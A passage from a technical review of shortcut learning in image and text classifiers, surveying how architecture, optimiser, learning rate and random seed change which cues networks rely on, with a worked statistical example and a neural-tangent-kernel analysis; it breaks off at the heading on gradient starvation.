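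Hermann and Lampinen measured how difficult colour, shape and texture were to read from networks before any training. In both AlexNet and the newer ResNet-50, colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained both architectures on images in which two of these features each determined the label perfectly. After training, both architectures still made colour easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable feature of the pair even became harder to read than it had been before training, although it predicted every label.

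A feature's readability before training can't be a consequence of what the network later learns, so it is a better candidate for an explanation than a measure taken from trained networks. But the researchers used it to predict readability after training, which shows whether a feature is present in the network's activity but not how much the output depends on it.

### An easy cue against a more reliable one

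A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a harder one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen found this using inputs of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from half of these digits. The hard cue, in the other half, required an exclusive-or, which no single linear layer can compute. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80% of the time.

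If the two cues err independently, the hard cue is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so following the easy cue lowers accuracy. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy cue was less predictive, so the result is not explained by an inability to learn the hard cue.

Hermann and colleagues built a generator that varies predictivity and availability separately. For each example it draws two numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. A larger μ separates the classes better, and μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9. Within a class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. The generator then produces an input of 100 numbers,

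x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut's contribution to the input larger, and so more available, but it adds no information. A classifier could recover both z_s and z_c exactly and undo the scaling.

To see which feature a trained network follows, the researchers ran it on 900 combinations of z_s and z_c from an evenly spaced grid and computed

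reliance = (2/n) (|Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,ᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,ᵢ)|).

Here n is the number of combinations and ŷ is the predicted class, coded as 0 or 1 so that the score runs from −1 to +1. A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. If both features cover the same range, a network that decides by the sign of 3z_s + z_c scores about 0.67. Because the score compares the two features, it is 0 both for a network that weighs them equally and for one that ignores them and always gives the same answer.

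Some use of the shortcut is sensible because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier from the network's score and call the difference the shortcut bias. For example, when the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the optimal classifier decides by the sign of roughly 0.27z_s + 0.66z_c and scores about −0.67. A network that scored 0 on the same data would look balanced but have a shortcut bias of 0.67.

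The first network tested was fully connected, with eight layers. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, it favoured the more available feature even if that feature was less predictive.

### Depth and activation functions

Hermann and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the network. The shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. On these data, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.

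They also changed the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its summed input. A linear activation at most rescales the sum, so the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and tanh compresses large values. With the same data and initial weights, networks with two hidden layers had a larger shortcut bias when they used ReLU or tanh than when they used a linear activation. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, and the researchers support this with a mathematical analysis of networks with one hidden layer.

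In this setting, changing the architecture can probably reverse the ranking of the two features. Linear networks stayed fairly close to the optimal classifier, which gives more weight to the more predictive feature, while the deep ReLU network sometimes favoured the less predictive one. But the reversal requires an extreme contrast between architectures, and almost no image classifier in use is linear. The effect of depth among nonlinear networks is more relevant in practice, and it changes how much they rely on each feature rather than reversing the ranking.

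### Larger objects and natural backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues used pictures of a coloured circle and square in which the circle carried the shortcut, and varied the circle's area from one to five times its base of 400 pixels. When the two cues were equally predictive, ResNet-18's shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. This may explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

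The researchers tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes. They set the bird type's predictivity of the label to 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and much less accurate where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. Networks trained to predict the label "attractive" for celebrities in CelebA responded to smiling in a similar way.

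Making the background less available weakened its influence. The networks classified more of the conflicting images by the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, or when they blurred the background, added noise to it, removed its colour or deleted patches of it. The effects were in the same direction for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, where the researchers trained only a new final layer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that the shortcut is more available than the true label in both Waterbirds and CelebA, although it calculates availability from a mathematical approximation of the network.

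How much these networks over-rely on the background depends on the classifier they are compared with. The optimal classifier in this experiment is given the true bird type, whereas ResNet-18 has to learn to recognise it from at most 1,200 training images. Suppose the bird type has a predictivity of 0.99 and the background 0.9, and a network identifies the bird type correctly 80% of the time and the background 95% of the time. Predicting the label from the bird would then be correct for 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 79.4% of images, and predicting it from the background for 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, so that network would do better by using the background. The experiment still shows that predictivity alone doesn't determine reliance, but relying on the background may be a good strategy given how accurately the network can recognise each feature.

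The comparison with the vectors does not have this problem. A linear classifier can extract both features from those inputs, so the bias comes from the network and its training.

### What a network represents and what its output uses

In all of these experiments, the cues competed for one output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by training networks to output several independent features separately, so each network had to use all of them. They then measured how much of the variation in hidden activity each feature explained.

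For images of coloured, textured shapes, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Despite this difference in the strength of representation, both kinds of network learned to predict all the features accurately.

The reversal also depended on the task. When the images contained three objects and the networks had to compare two of them, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, as the networks without residual connections did. Follow-up tests suggested that fewer possible answers per feature and more objects in the image both contributed to the change.

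The amount of variation a feature explains in a network's hidden activity can be a misleading measure of how strongly the output responds to that feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on binary inputs. One output reported a single input value, which was easy, and another reported whether the sum of four others was odd, which was harder. The network got both right, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The researchers then shifted the activity along the direction associated with each feature. A shift along either direction could reverse every answer about that feature without affecting the other, but the hard feature needed a smaller shift. Its output therefore responded more strongly per unit of hidden activity, even though the feature explained less of the variation.

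Similarly, Sixt and colleagues found that changing the bend of the spine changed the hidden features a lot but had no consistent effect on the logit. In both cases, ranking the features by how much hidden activity they account for would give the wrong idea of how much the output depends on them.

How a network represents features can still affect which ones a later classifier relies on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activity of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. Both features predicted the new label equally well, but when both were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one. Many developers build classifiers by adding new layers to a network that someone else has trained, so these classifiers could inherit a preference from the earlier training.

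### Do transformers rely on shortcuts more than convolutional networks?

Recent comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers have produced opposite results. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) inserted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into every training image, at a position that indicated the class. They used two datasets of digits, one of clothing, and one of everyday objects and animals. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. On all four datasets, vision transformers lost the most accuracy when the square was absent, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks.

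Convolutional networks are poorly suited to using this shortcut. They apply the same filters everywhere and often pool the results over large areas, which discards some information about position. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting a convolutional network to avoid the location shortcut in their images of stars and moons.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how well a network can classify images without the square. A network that recognises digits very well might lose little accuracy when the square is removed, even if a square in the wrong position would change many of its predictions. The horns and grass example had the same problem. Moving the square to the position that indicates a different class would measure its influence more directly.

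*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used texture as the shortcut and tested networks on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. In a task with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network chose the class indicated by the texture in 87.9% of these images, and a small vision transformer did so in 93.7%.

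The researchers found a much larger difference in a second experiment. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and varied how often the texture matched the digit in early training. They then added a stage of training biased towards the texture. They compared TinyCNN, a convolutional network, with TinyPatchAttention, which uses attention between patches like a transformer. The table shows both networks' answers on test images in which digit and texture conflicted.

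| Texture matched the digit in early training | Network | Answered by digit | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of images | TinyCNN | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| 25% of images | TinyPatchAttention | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| 100% of images | TinyCNN | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| 100% of images | TinyPatchAttention | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Making the texture more reliable increased its influence in both networks. But in the last two rows, TinyCNN almost always followed the texture, while TinyPatchAttention followed the digit more often than the texture, though only by about 8 percentage points. This is the clearest case among these comparisons between nonlinear networks in which the architecture changed which cue a network followed more often, but both networks are far smaller than those used in practice.

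Together with the white-square results, these results give little support to a general claim that transformers rely on shortcuts more, or less, than convolutional networks. The type of shortcut may partly explain why the results differ, since convolutional networks tend to discard absolute position. But it cannot be the full explanation, because the two texture experiments also disagree. In the task with four shapes, the small convolutional network followed the texture slightly less often than the small transformer, whereas with the digits, TinyCNN followed it far more often than TinyPatchAttention. The white-square and texture experiments also differed in training and in how they measured reliance.

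Two transformers can also differ in how much they rely on a cue. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that processes only some of each image's patches. The researchers tinted every training image with a colour specific to its class, then tested on untinted images. Their results suggest that the new model relied less on the tint than DeiT, a standard vision transformer, especially when the new model could process more patches.

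### Larger pretrained networks

Park and colleagues also tested larger and newer networks, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the transformers ViT and Swin, and two networks trained on very large image collections, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They kept these networks' weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the features, again using textured digits.

When the texture always matched the digit in the classifier's training data, an average of 0.5% of answers on conflicting images were correct and 97.5% followed the texture, across ten sets of features. No set can have given more than about 5% correct answers, since that alone would bring the average of ten to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, each set must have followed the texture at least about 75% of the time. The answers therefore followed the texture far more often than the digit for all ten sets, which included raw pixels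 and two networks with random weights as well as modern pretrained networks.

The result for photographs is less conclusive. When textures were laid over photographs of objects and animals, linear classifiers trained on seven sets of features gave the correct answer 11.4% of the time on average and followed the texture 85.5% of the time. An average like this is possible even if one of the seven classifiers ignored the texture entirely. The tests also show only how easily a linear classifier can pick up a shortcut from existing features, not which cue a ConvNeXt or a Swin would follow if all of its weights were trained on the same images.

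Park and colleagues trained all the weights of two convolutional networks, a small one and a ResNet-18, on the photographs with textures. When the texture matched the object in 10% of the early training images, which is chance for ten classes, the networks followed the texture in 6.8% of images where the two conflicted. After one pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive, this rose to 82.7%, and after 48 passes it was 100% in both networks. A difference in how strongly two architectures rely on a shortcut may therefore partly reflect how quickly each learns it, and could shrink or disappear with longer training.

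### Ranking and degree

A change of architecture seems more likely to alter the ranking of the cues when the original network relies on them to similar degrees. Suppose one network has the logit 4c + t, where c is colour and t is texture, and another architecture doubles the weight on texture. Colour still ranks first, but if the original logit were 1.2c + t, the same doubling would put texture first.

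This fits the experiments reasonably well. Colour was far easier to learn than the other dSprites cues, and it came first in three very different architectures. For TinyPatchAttention, the digit and the texture were closer in difficulty, and their order differed from the order in the convolutional network. A cue that is much easier than the others will probably come first in most nonlinear architectures, but the order of two cues of similar difficulty is hard to predict without training the network and measuring it.

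The evidence for a shared ranking is also mostly about which cue ranks first. Nearly all of these studies recorded predicted classes, which don't reveal the influence of a cue that never determines the prediction. In the dSprites experiment, the fully connected network and the transformer had the same score for scale, shape and orientation as long as colour was available, so their reliance on those three cues might differ considerably without the scores showing it.

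A renderer could fill this gap with one set of images for every network. The 55,000 images needed to estimate total effects for the ten factors of Two4Two would work for a fully connected network, a ResNet and a transformer. If all three were trained with the same optimiser and several seeds each, comparing their total effects would show how much the architecture changes the reliance on each factor, including those that rarely change a prediction.

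## Varying the optimiser, the training settings and the initial weights

The optimiser, learning rate and seed can still vary when the images and architecture are fixed. In the toy model of red circles and blue squares, the seed alone determined whether colour or shape dominated. In experiments with real networks, the seed has a large effect on some tasks and almost none on others. The optimiser and learning rate also seem to matter, but most of the evidence comes from accuracy on altered test data, not from changing one factor at a time.

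### A hundred runs with almost the same accuracy

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. The paper links this to a lack of positivity, meaning that the training data do not contain the cases that would distinguish a sound rule from a shortcut.

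D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by varying an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, and comparing the resulting networks on stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. Some stress tests compare subgroups, and others shift the whole test distribution. Contrastive tests, like tests on image pairs, change an input in a specified way and compare the outputs. They found signs of underspecification in every application they studied, including computer vision and medical imaging. They argue that a flaw forced by the data would appear in all identically trained networks.

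McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, examined such differences in detail for a language task. They started from BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pretrained weights, but the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples both varied, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

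The cue was word overlap. A sentence often implies another that reuses its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table compares accuracy on ordinary test sentences with accuracy on sentences where overlap suggests the wrong answer.

| Test sentences | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
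| Same words in a different arrangement, all types | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one with the roles reversed | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Second sentence is an unbroken part of the first | 1% | 14% | 5% |

The scores for swapped subjects and objects span 66 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary scores. Every run scored at least 93% on each of the three main kinds of sentence when overlap suggested the right answer, so the low scores are not explained by the runs being generally unable to do the task.

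McCoy and colleagues inferred reliance on overlap from these accuracies. But a run might also score higher because its classifier has a higher threshold for answering "implies", even if it is no more sensitive to word order than the other runs. To separate these explanations, one could keep the first sentence fixed, swap the subject and object of the second, and subtract the logits. A shift in the threshold would cancel, as a constant does in an image pair.

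The runs also seem to fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that runs that handled rearranged words relatively well and runs that failed lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight space with low training loss.

### Changing only the initial weights

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, isolated the effect of the initial weights by training ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on the same images in the same order. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copies reached test accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%.

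To compare the copies, Mehrer and colleagues ran 1,000 test images through each and measured how much a layer's activity differed between every pair of images, giving 499,500 distances per network. They squared the correlation between two networks' lists of distances to get the share of variance the lists have in common. Averaged over all pairs of networks, this share fell to 44% in the last layer. In a second architecture it fell to 71%, and in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, its lowest value was 62%. For the first architecture, the loss of agreement was comparable to that from training on entirely different photographs of the same classes.

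The average positions of the ten classes were much more stable, with 88% shared variance in the last layer. Most of the disagreement was in how images of the same class were arranged relative to each other.

This shows that initial weights alone can change a network's internal representations, but it does not measure how much the network relies on any cue. Two networks could represent photographs of cats differently while their logits change in the same way as colour and shape vary.

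### Why some experiments find a stable order of cues

All ten initialisations that Scimeca and colleagues tried led to networks that followed colour. Several differences between the experiments help explain why the BERT runs, by contrast, varied widely.

Ten runs can easily miss an uncommon outcome. If a share q of initialisations led the network to rely on a different cue, the chance that ten runs would all miss it is (1 − q)¹⁰, which is above 5% for any q up to about 26%. With a hundred runs, that threshold falls to about 3%.

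Some failures were also consistent across the BERT runs. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences, or above 14% when the second sentence was an unbroken part of the first, so all 100 networks mostly gave the answer that overlap suggested. The large variation appeared in cases with an average score further from zero, such as the swap of subject and object.

Accuracy on conflicting cues is also a poor measure of how much reliance varies. It can hide differences between seeds when one cue dominates, as with the networks 4c and 3c + s, where c is colour and s is shape, and it exaggerates them when the two cues are nearly balanced. Networks with logits 2.1c + 1.9s and 1.9c + 2.1s give opposite answers for every blue circle and red square, although their weights on each cue differ by only about 10%.

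The architecture may also determine how much the seed matters. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. For some types, the copies consistently learned the same rule, while for others, some copies strongly favoured one rule and some the other.

Networks trained from different seeds can all rely on the same cue even when the data do not determine which cue they use. All ten networks relied on colour in the dSprites experiment, although the four cues were equally predictive. Comparing seeds detects underspecification when the runs rely on different cues, but misses it when the training procedure consistently favours one.

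### Adam and gradient descent

The optimiser could contribute to such a preference. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam divides the step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. A network trained with Adam may therefore be more likely to rely on a cue that produces only small gradients at the start.

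Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in most of their experiments on standard datasets. The experiment closest to a direct measurement of feature reliance used handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. Zeros formed one class and had a red patch, while ones and twos formed the other and had a green patch. After training two-layer networks on these images, the researchers switched the patch colours in the test images. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the switched images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly.

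Switching the patch changes a single factor, but the researchers report only the accuracy after the switch. If both networks classified nearly all the unaltered test images correctly, the switch flipped about 33% of predictions under SGD and 14% under Adam. The flips under SGD may all come from one class. If the three digits were equally common, a network that answered "one or two" for every altered image would score 66.7%. Separate flip rates for each class would show whether this happened. The researchers also report only one number per optimiser, without the spread between seeds.

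Vasudeva and colleagues did report a spread for Dominoes, a task in which each image has a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle defines the class, and each digit usually appears with the same vehicle. They trained five ResNet-18s per optimiser and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of digit and vehicle. In a second test, they blacked out the digits.

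| Digit matches vehicle in training | Test images | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of images | Digit visible | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
| 95% of images | Digit blacked out | 1.7% ± 1.8 | 20.6% ± 5.8 |
| 99% of images | Digit visible | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.2% ± 0.3 |
| 99% of images | Digit blacked out | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.4% ± 0.6 |

At 95%, Adam's advantage is much larger than the spread between runs. But networks trained with Adam still misclassified about 86% of the worst group, presumably because they relied on the digit there. Adam seems to have reduced reliance on the digit without making the vehicle the dominant cue in those images. At 99%, the two optimisers gave almost the same result.

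Blacking out the digit is also a direct intervention, but worst-group accuracy is a crude summary of the results. A network that predicts "truck" whenever the digit is missing scores 0% on cars, even if replacing a truck with a car changes its logit considerably. Changing the vehicle while keeping the same black rectangle, then subtracting the logits, would reveal that effect.

The evidence is weaker for realistic images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy over four runs averaged 71.95% with SGD and 73.44% with Adam, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 2.57 points. On CelebA, the averages were 67.64% and 68.19%, with standard deviations of about 3 points. Vasudeva and colleagues call Adam's worst-group accuracy significantly better across their benchmarks, but these two gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On two text datasets, the gaps were far larger, at about 13 and 26 points.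 For the image datasets, the researchers tried several learning rates and weight decays for Adam but used a single setting from earlier work for SGD, which could favour Adam.

The scale of the initial weights may interact with the optimiser. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on 50 binary inputs, one of which was a simple cue that matched the label 90% of the time. They then fitted a new final layer to recover this cue from the trained network. Across four ways of drawing the initial weights, the correlation with the cue ranged from 0.54 to 0.95 after SGD and from 0.36 to 0.42 after Adam. This correlation measures whether the cue is still present in the network's activity, not how much the original output depended on it.

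Scimeca and colleagues trained only one of their three architectures, the transformer, with SGD. If SGD strengthens the preference for simple cues, it may also have contributed to the transformer's strong preference for colour.

### Larger learning rates

The learning rate scales each step the optimiser takes. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied it while training several architectures on images with shortcuts. In one dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photograph defined the class, and the digit agreed with it in 90% of the training images but carried no information about it in the test set. A ResNet-18's average test accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%, depending on the learning rate. The researchers used at least three seeds for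 each setting and generally trained until the network classified every training image correctly.

On coloured handwritten digits, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. The result of comparing architectures at a single learning rate could therefore depend on which rate is used.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps make the logits grow quickly, so that a network that has begun to follow the shortcut becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose 25 of 1,000 training images contradict the shortcut, and a two-class network follows it with logits of +2 or −2. The loss gradient at the logit then has a size of 0.88 for each exception and 0.12 for each of the other images, so the exceptions supply only 16% of the total. If the logits grow to +6 and −6, the sizes become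 0.998 and 0.002, and the exceptions supply 91%. Training then strongly favours learning features that classify the exceptions correctly.

This mechanism needs some exceptions in the training data, so it could not act on the red circles and blue squares, where colour and shape always agree. In support of it, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks scored higher on the unbiased test when the exceptions' peak share of the training loss was larger. That is a correlation across runs, so the learning rate might also improve accuracy in other ways.

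Accuracy on the unbiased test does not isolate reliance on the shortcut either. A network would score about 50% if it ignored the digit but recognised only half of the photographs, or if it recognised nearly all of them but followed the digit half the time. A larger learning rate could therefore raise the score by improving recognition of the photographs, without reducing reliance on the digit. Changing the digit above the same photograph would distinguish these cases.

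The researchers also compared networks by how strongly individual units responded to each class and by which pixels an explanation method highlighted. Neither comparison changes a generative factor, and the second depends on the accuracy of the explanation method.

Their results suggest that a larger learning rate for SGD might have narrowed Adam's advantage on Dominoes. Vasudeva and colleagues trained the SGD networks there with an initial rate of 0.001, which was also the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues used for ResNet-18 on a similar task. A low learning rate is a less plausible explanation for the experiment with coloured patches, where the rate for SGD was 0.1.

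Barsbey and colleagues also varied the batch size (the number of images per step), momentum, penalties on large weights, and two methods that change the loss or the search for a minimum. Large learning rates matched or outperformed these alternatives on a combination of unbiased accuracy, compressibility and response to the defining feature. Adding a penalty on large weights to a large learning rate sometimes improved this combination further. In these comparisons too, they inferred reliance from accuracy and internal activity.

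Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can make networks from different runs more alike. Mehrer and colleagues found that switching off 60% of units raised the agreement between networks in the last layer from 44% to 64.7%, but higher rates lowered it again. Longer training made the networks less alike, and they were most similar after the first pass through the data. Networks that differ internally can still rely on the same cues. On Park and colleagues' textured photographs, longer training led two different architectures to depend completely on texture.

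McCoy and colleagues used the same pretrained BERT weights for every run. They suggest that repeating the pretraining each time might have produced even larger differences.

### Measuring several networks on the same image pairs

To test directly whether an optimiser changes reliance, a researcher could train several networks with each optimiser and run the same image pairs through all of them. The scores will vary because the networks differ and because each score comes from a finite number of pairs. Only the variation caused by differences between the networks can be used to measure the effect of the seed.

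Training runs can vary much more in their error on a test set than on the distribution from which the test set came. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares the two for ordinary test error, using 1,000 training runs each of two versions of BERT. For the smaller version, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the distribution. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for about 7% of the observed variance for the smaller version and 86% for the larger one.

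Splitting the image pairs into two random halves gives a simple way to separate them. If a network scores high on both halves, it probably differs from the others. If it scores high on only one, the particular pairs are a more likely explanation. With M networks, and scores aᵢ and bᵢ for network i on the two halves, the covariance

C = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (M − 1)

estimates the variance between networks without the sampling error, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Using the same pairs for every network helps as well. If one half happens to contain many pairs that flip easily, this raises the average for that half and largely cancels when networks are compared.

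The following are invented prediction flip rates for ten networks, each trained on Two4Two images with a different seed and tested on 5,000 image pairs that differ only in block shape.

| Optimiser | Seed | First 2,500 pairs | Other 2,500 pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| SGD | 2 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| SGD | 3 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| SGD | 4 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
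| SGD | 5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Adam | 6 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Adam | 7 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Adam | 8 | 7.8% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Adam | 9 | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Adam | 10 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The SGD networks have a mean of 4.5% and a variance of 1.63 squared percentage points. The covariance between their two halves is 1.56, so about 96% of the variance reflects differences between networks. The Adam networks have a mean of 6.5%, a variance of 1.75 and a covariance of 1.69.

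The difference between the optimisers is 2.0 points. Because the networks are the independent units, the standard error of the difference is √(1.63/5 + 1.75/5), or 0.82 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. This is moderate evidence that Adam increases the flip rate for shape. Treating the 25,000 results per optimiser as independent would understate the standard error as 0.20 points and put the difference almost ten standard errors from zero.

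Using ten times as many image pairs would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.82 to about 0.81, while doubling the number of networks would reduce it to about 0.58. Once each network has a few thousand pairs, training more networks is usually better than adding more pairs.

The researcher can also use the same pairs to calculate total effects and logit changes. The researcher should then rank the factors separately for each network, because averages alone don't show how often one factor has a larger effect than another. For example, if the average total effect is 0.30 for colour and 0.25 for shape, colour might have the larger effect in every network or in just over half of them.

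A fair comparison of optimisers requires a similar search over learning rates for each one, with the rate chosen by ordinary validation accuracy. Choosing the rate by performance on conflicting cues would select for the outcome under study. Reporting results at several rates for each optimiser would also be useful, since changing the rate could affect the results more than switching between SGD and Adam.

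A further experiment could separate the effects of the initial weights and the data order, both of which the seed controls. Combining five sets of initial weights with five data orders gives 25 networks. The initial weights matter most if networks that share them have similar reliance whatever the data order, and the data order matters most if networks that share it have similar reliance whatever the initial weights. If neither group is consistent, the result depends on the particular combination or on other randomness in training. Repeating some of the runs with the same initial weights and data order would show how much variation that other randomness causes.

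## Mathematical accounts of why networks prefer some features

In the experiments on architecture and training, networks often relied most on larger objects, colours and other easily extracted cues. Three proposed mathematical explanations start from different quantities: the similarity between images, the gradient, and the share of weight settings that produce a given rule. They also define "feature" differently, so more than one can be right.

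### How training on one image affects another

A training step on one image also changes the network's output on other images. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the output f(x) with respect to every weight. If a step with learning rate η pushes the output for image x′ with strength r, the output for another image x changes by about η r k(x, x′), where

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two images are to a network by comparing the slopes of its output with respect to its weights. It is large when the same weights affect the output for both images. In a very wide network, these slopes barely change during training, so the kernel stays nearly fixed. Training then amounts to kernel regression, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images.

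Hermann and colleagues applied this approximation to their artificial vectors, in which the amplifications α_s and α_c set the availability of the shortcut and the core feature. The kernels depend only on lengths and angles, so they could reduce each 100-number input to two numbers, α_s z_s and α_c z_c. For a linear network, the kernel is the product x · x′. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, it is

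k(x, x′) = |x| |x′| h(u), with h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. To make the calculation manageable, they replaced h(u) with the polynomial 0.265(1 + u)². They also assumed that the examples of each class lie very close to the class average, which is m = (α_s μ_s, α_c μ_c) for one class and −m for the other.

Under these assumptions, a linear network can learn only one pattern of outputs, m · x, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A ReLU network can also learn a second pattern, |x|(1 + cos²θ), where θ is the angle between x and m. This pattern has the same value at m and −m. The trained network's function is a mixture of the patterns available to it.

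### What amplifying a feature changes

Hermann and colleagues then multiplied one feature's amplification by a factor b, recalculated the weight of each pattern, and measured the alignment between the old function and the new one. The alignment equals 1 if the two functions differ only in size. A linear network has just one pattern to reweight, so its alignment stays at 1 whichever feature they rescale. They prove in this sense that linear networks have no availability bias.

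In a ReLU network, rescaling can change the mixture. If it turns m through an angle θ, it multiplies the weight of the first pattern by cos θ and that of the second by (1 + cos²θ)/2, apart from a factor common to both. Suppose m = (2, 1), so the shortcut is twice as large as the core feature. Removing the shortcut turns m by 63 degrees and multiplies the weights by 0.45 and 0.60. Removing the core feature turns m by only 27 degrees and multiplies them by 0.894 and 0.900, which leaves the mixture almost unchanged. The alignment falls to 0.990 when the shortcut is removed but stays above 0.99999 when the core feature is removed, so the function is more sensitive to the shortcut.

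For very small changes, the two features are much harder to tell apart. Hermann and colleagues had to take the ninth derivative of the alignment with respect to b before they found a difference in sensitivity:

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670 (pq)⁸ (p² − q²) / (p² + q²)⁹,

where p = α_s μ_s, q = α_c μ_c, and ζ is the derivative for each feature. The sign depends only on which product is larger. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the corresponding values of μ are 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut should prevail once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but it is a poor guide to its size.

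Amplification can also change how much a linear network relies on a feature, despite the result for linear networks. Since x consists of α_s z_s and α_c z_c, the pattern m · x equals α_s² μ_s z_s + α_c² μ_c z_c, so tripling α_s would multiply the effect of changing z_s by nine. The alignment does not reflect this because the calculation keeps the original pattern and changes only its weight. The small bias of the linear networks in the experiments probably comes from training with squared error instead. When the examples of a class are spread out, a linear network trained this way for long enough approaches the least-squares fit, which compensates for any rescaling of the inputs.

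The polynomial seems the least harmful of the simplifications. Hermann and colleagues repeated the calculation with the true ReLU kernel and 50 training examples and found the same trend. The assumption of tightly clustered classes is more troubling. If the examples barely vary, both features classify nearly all of them correctly, so the calculation cannot show what happens when one feature is often wrong. The check with the true kernel had the same limitation, because the class averages lay at least ten standard deviations from the boundary on each feature.

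The analysis also covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not explain why deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. Its fixed kernel prevents the hidden layer from learning new features, which is a large part of what ordinary networks do during training.

### Gradient starvation

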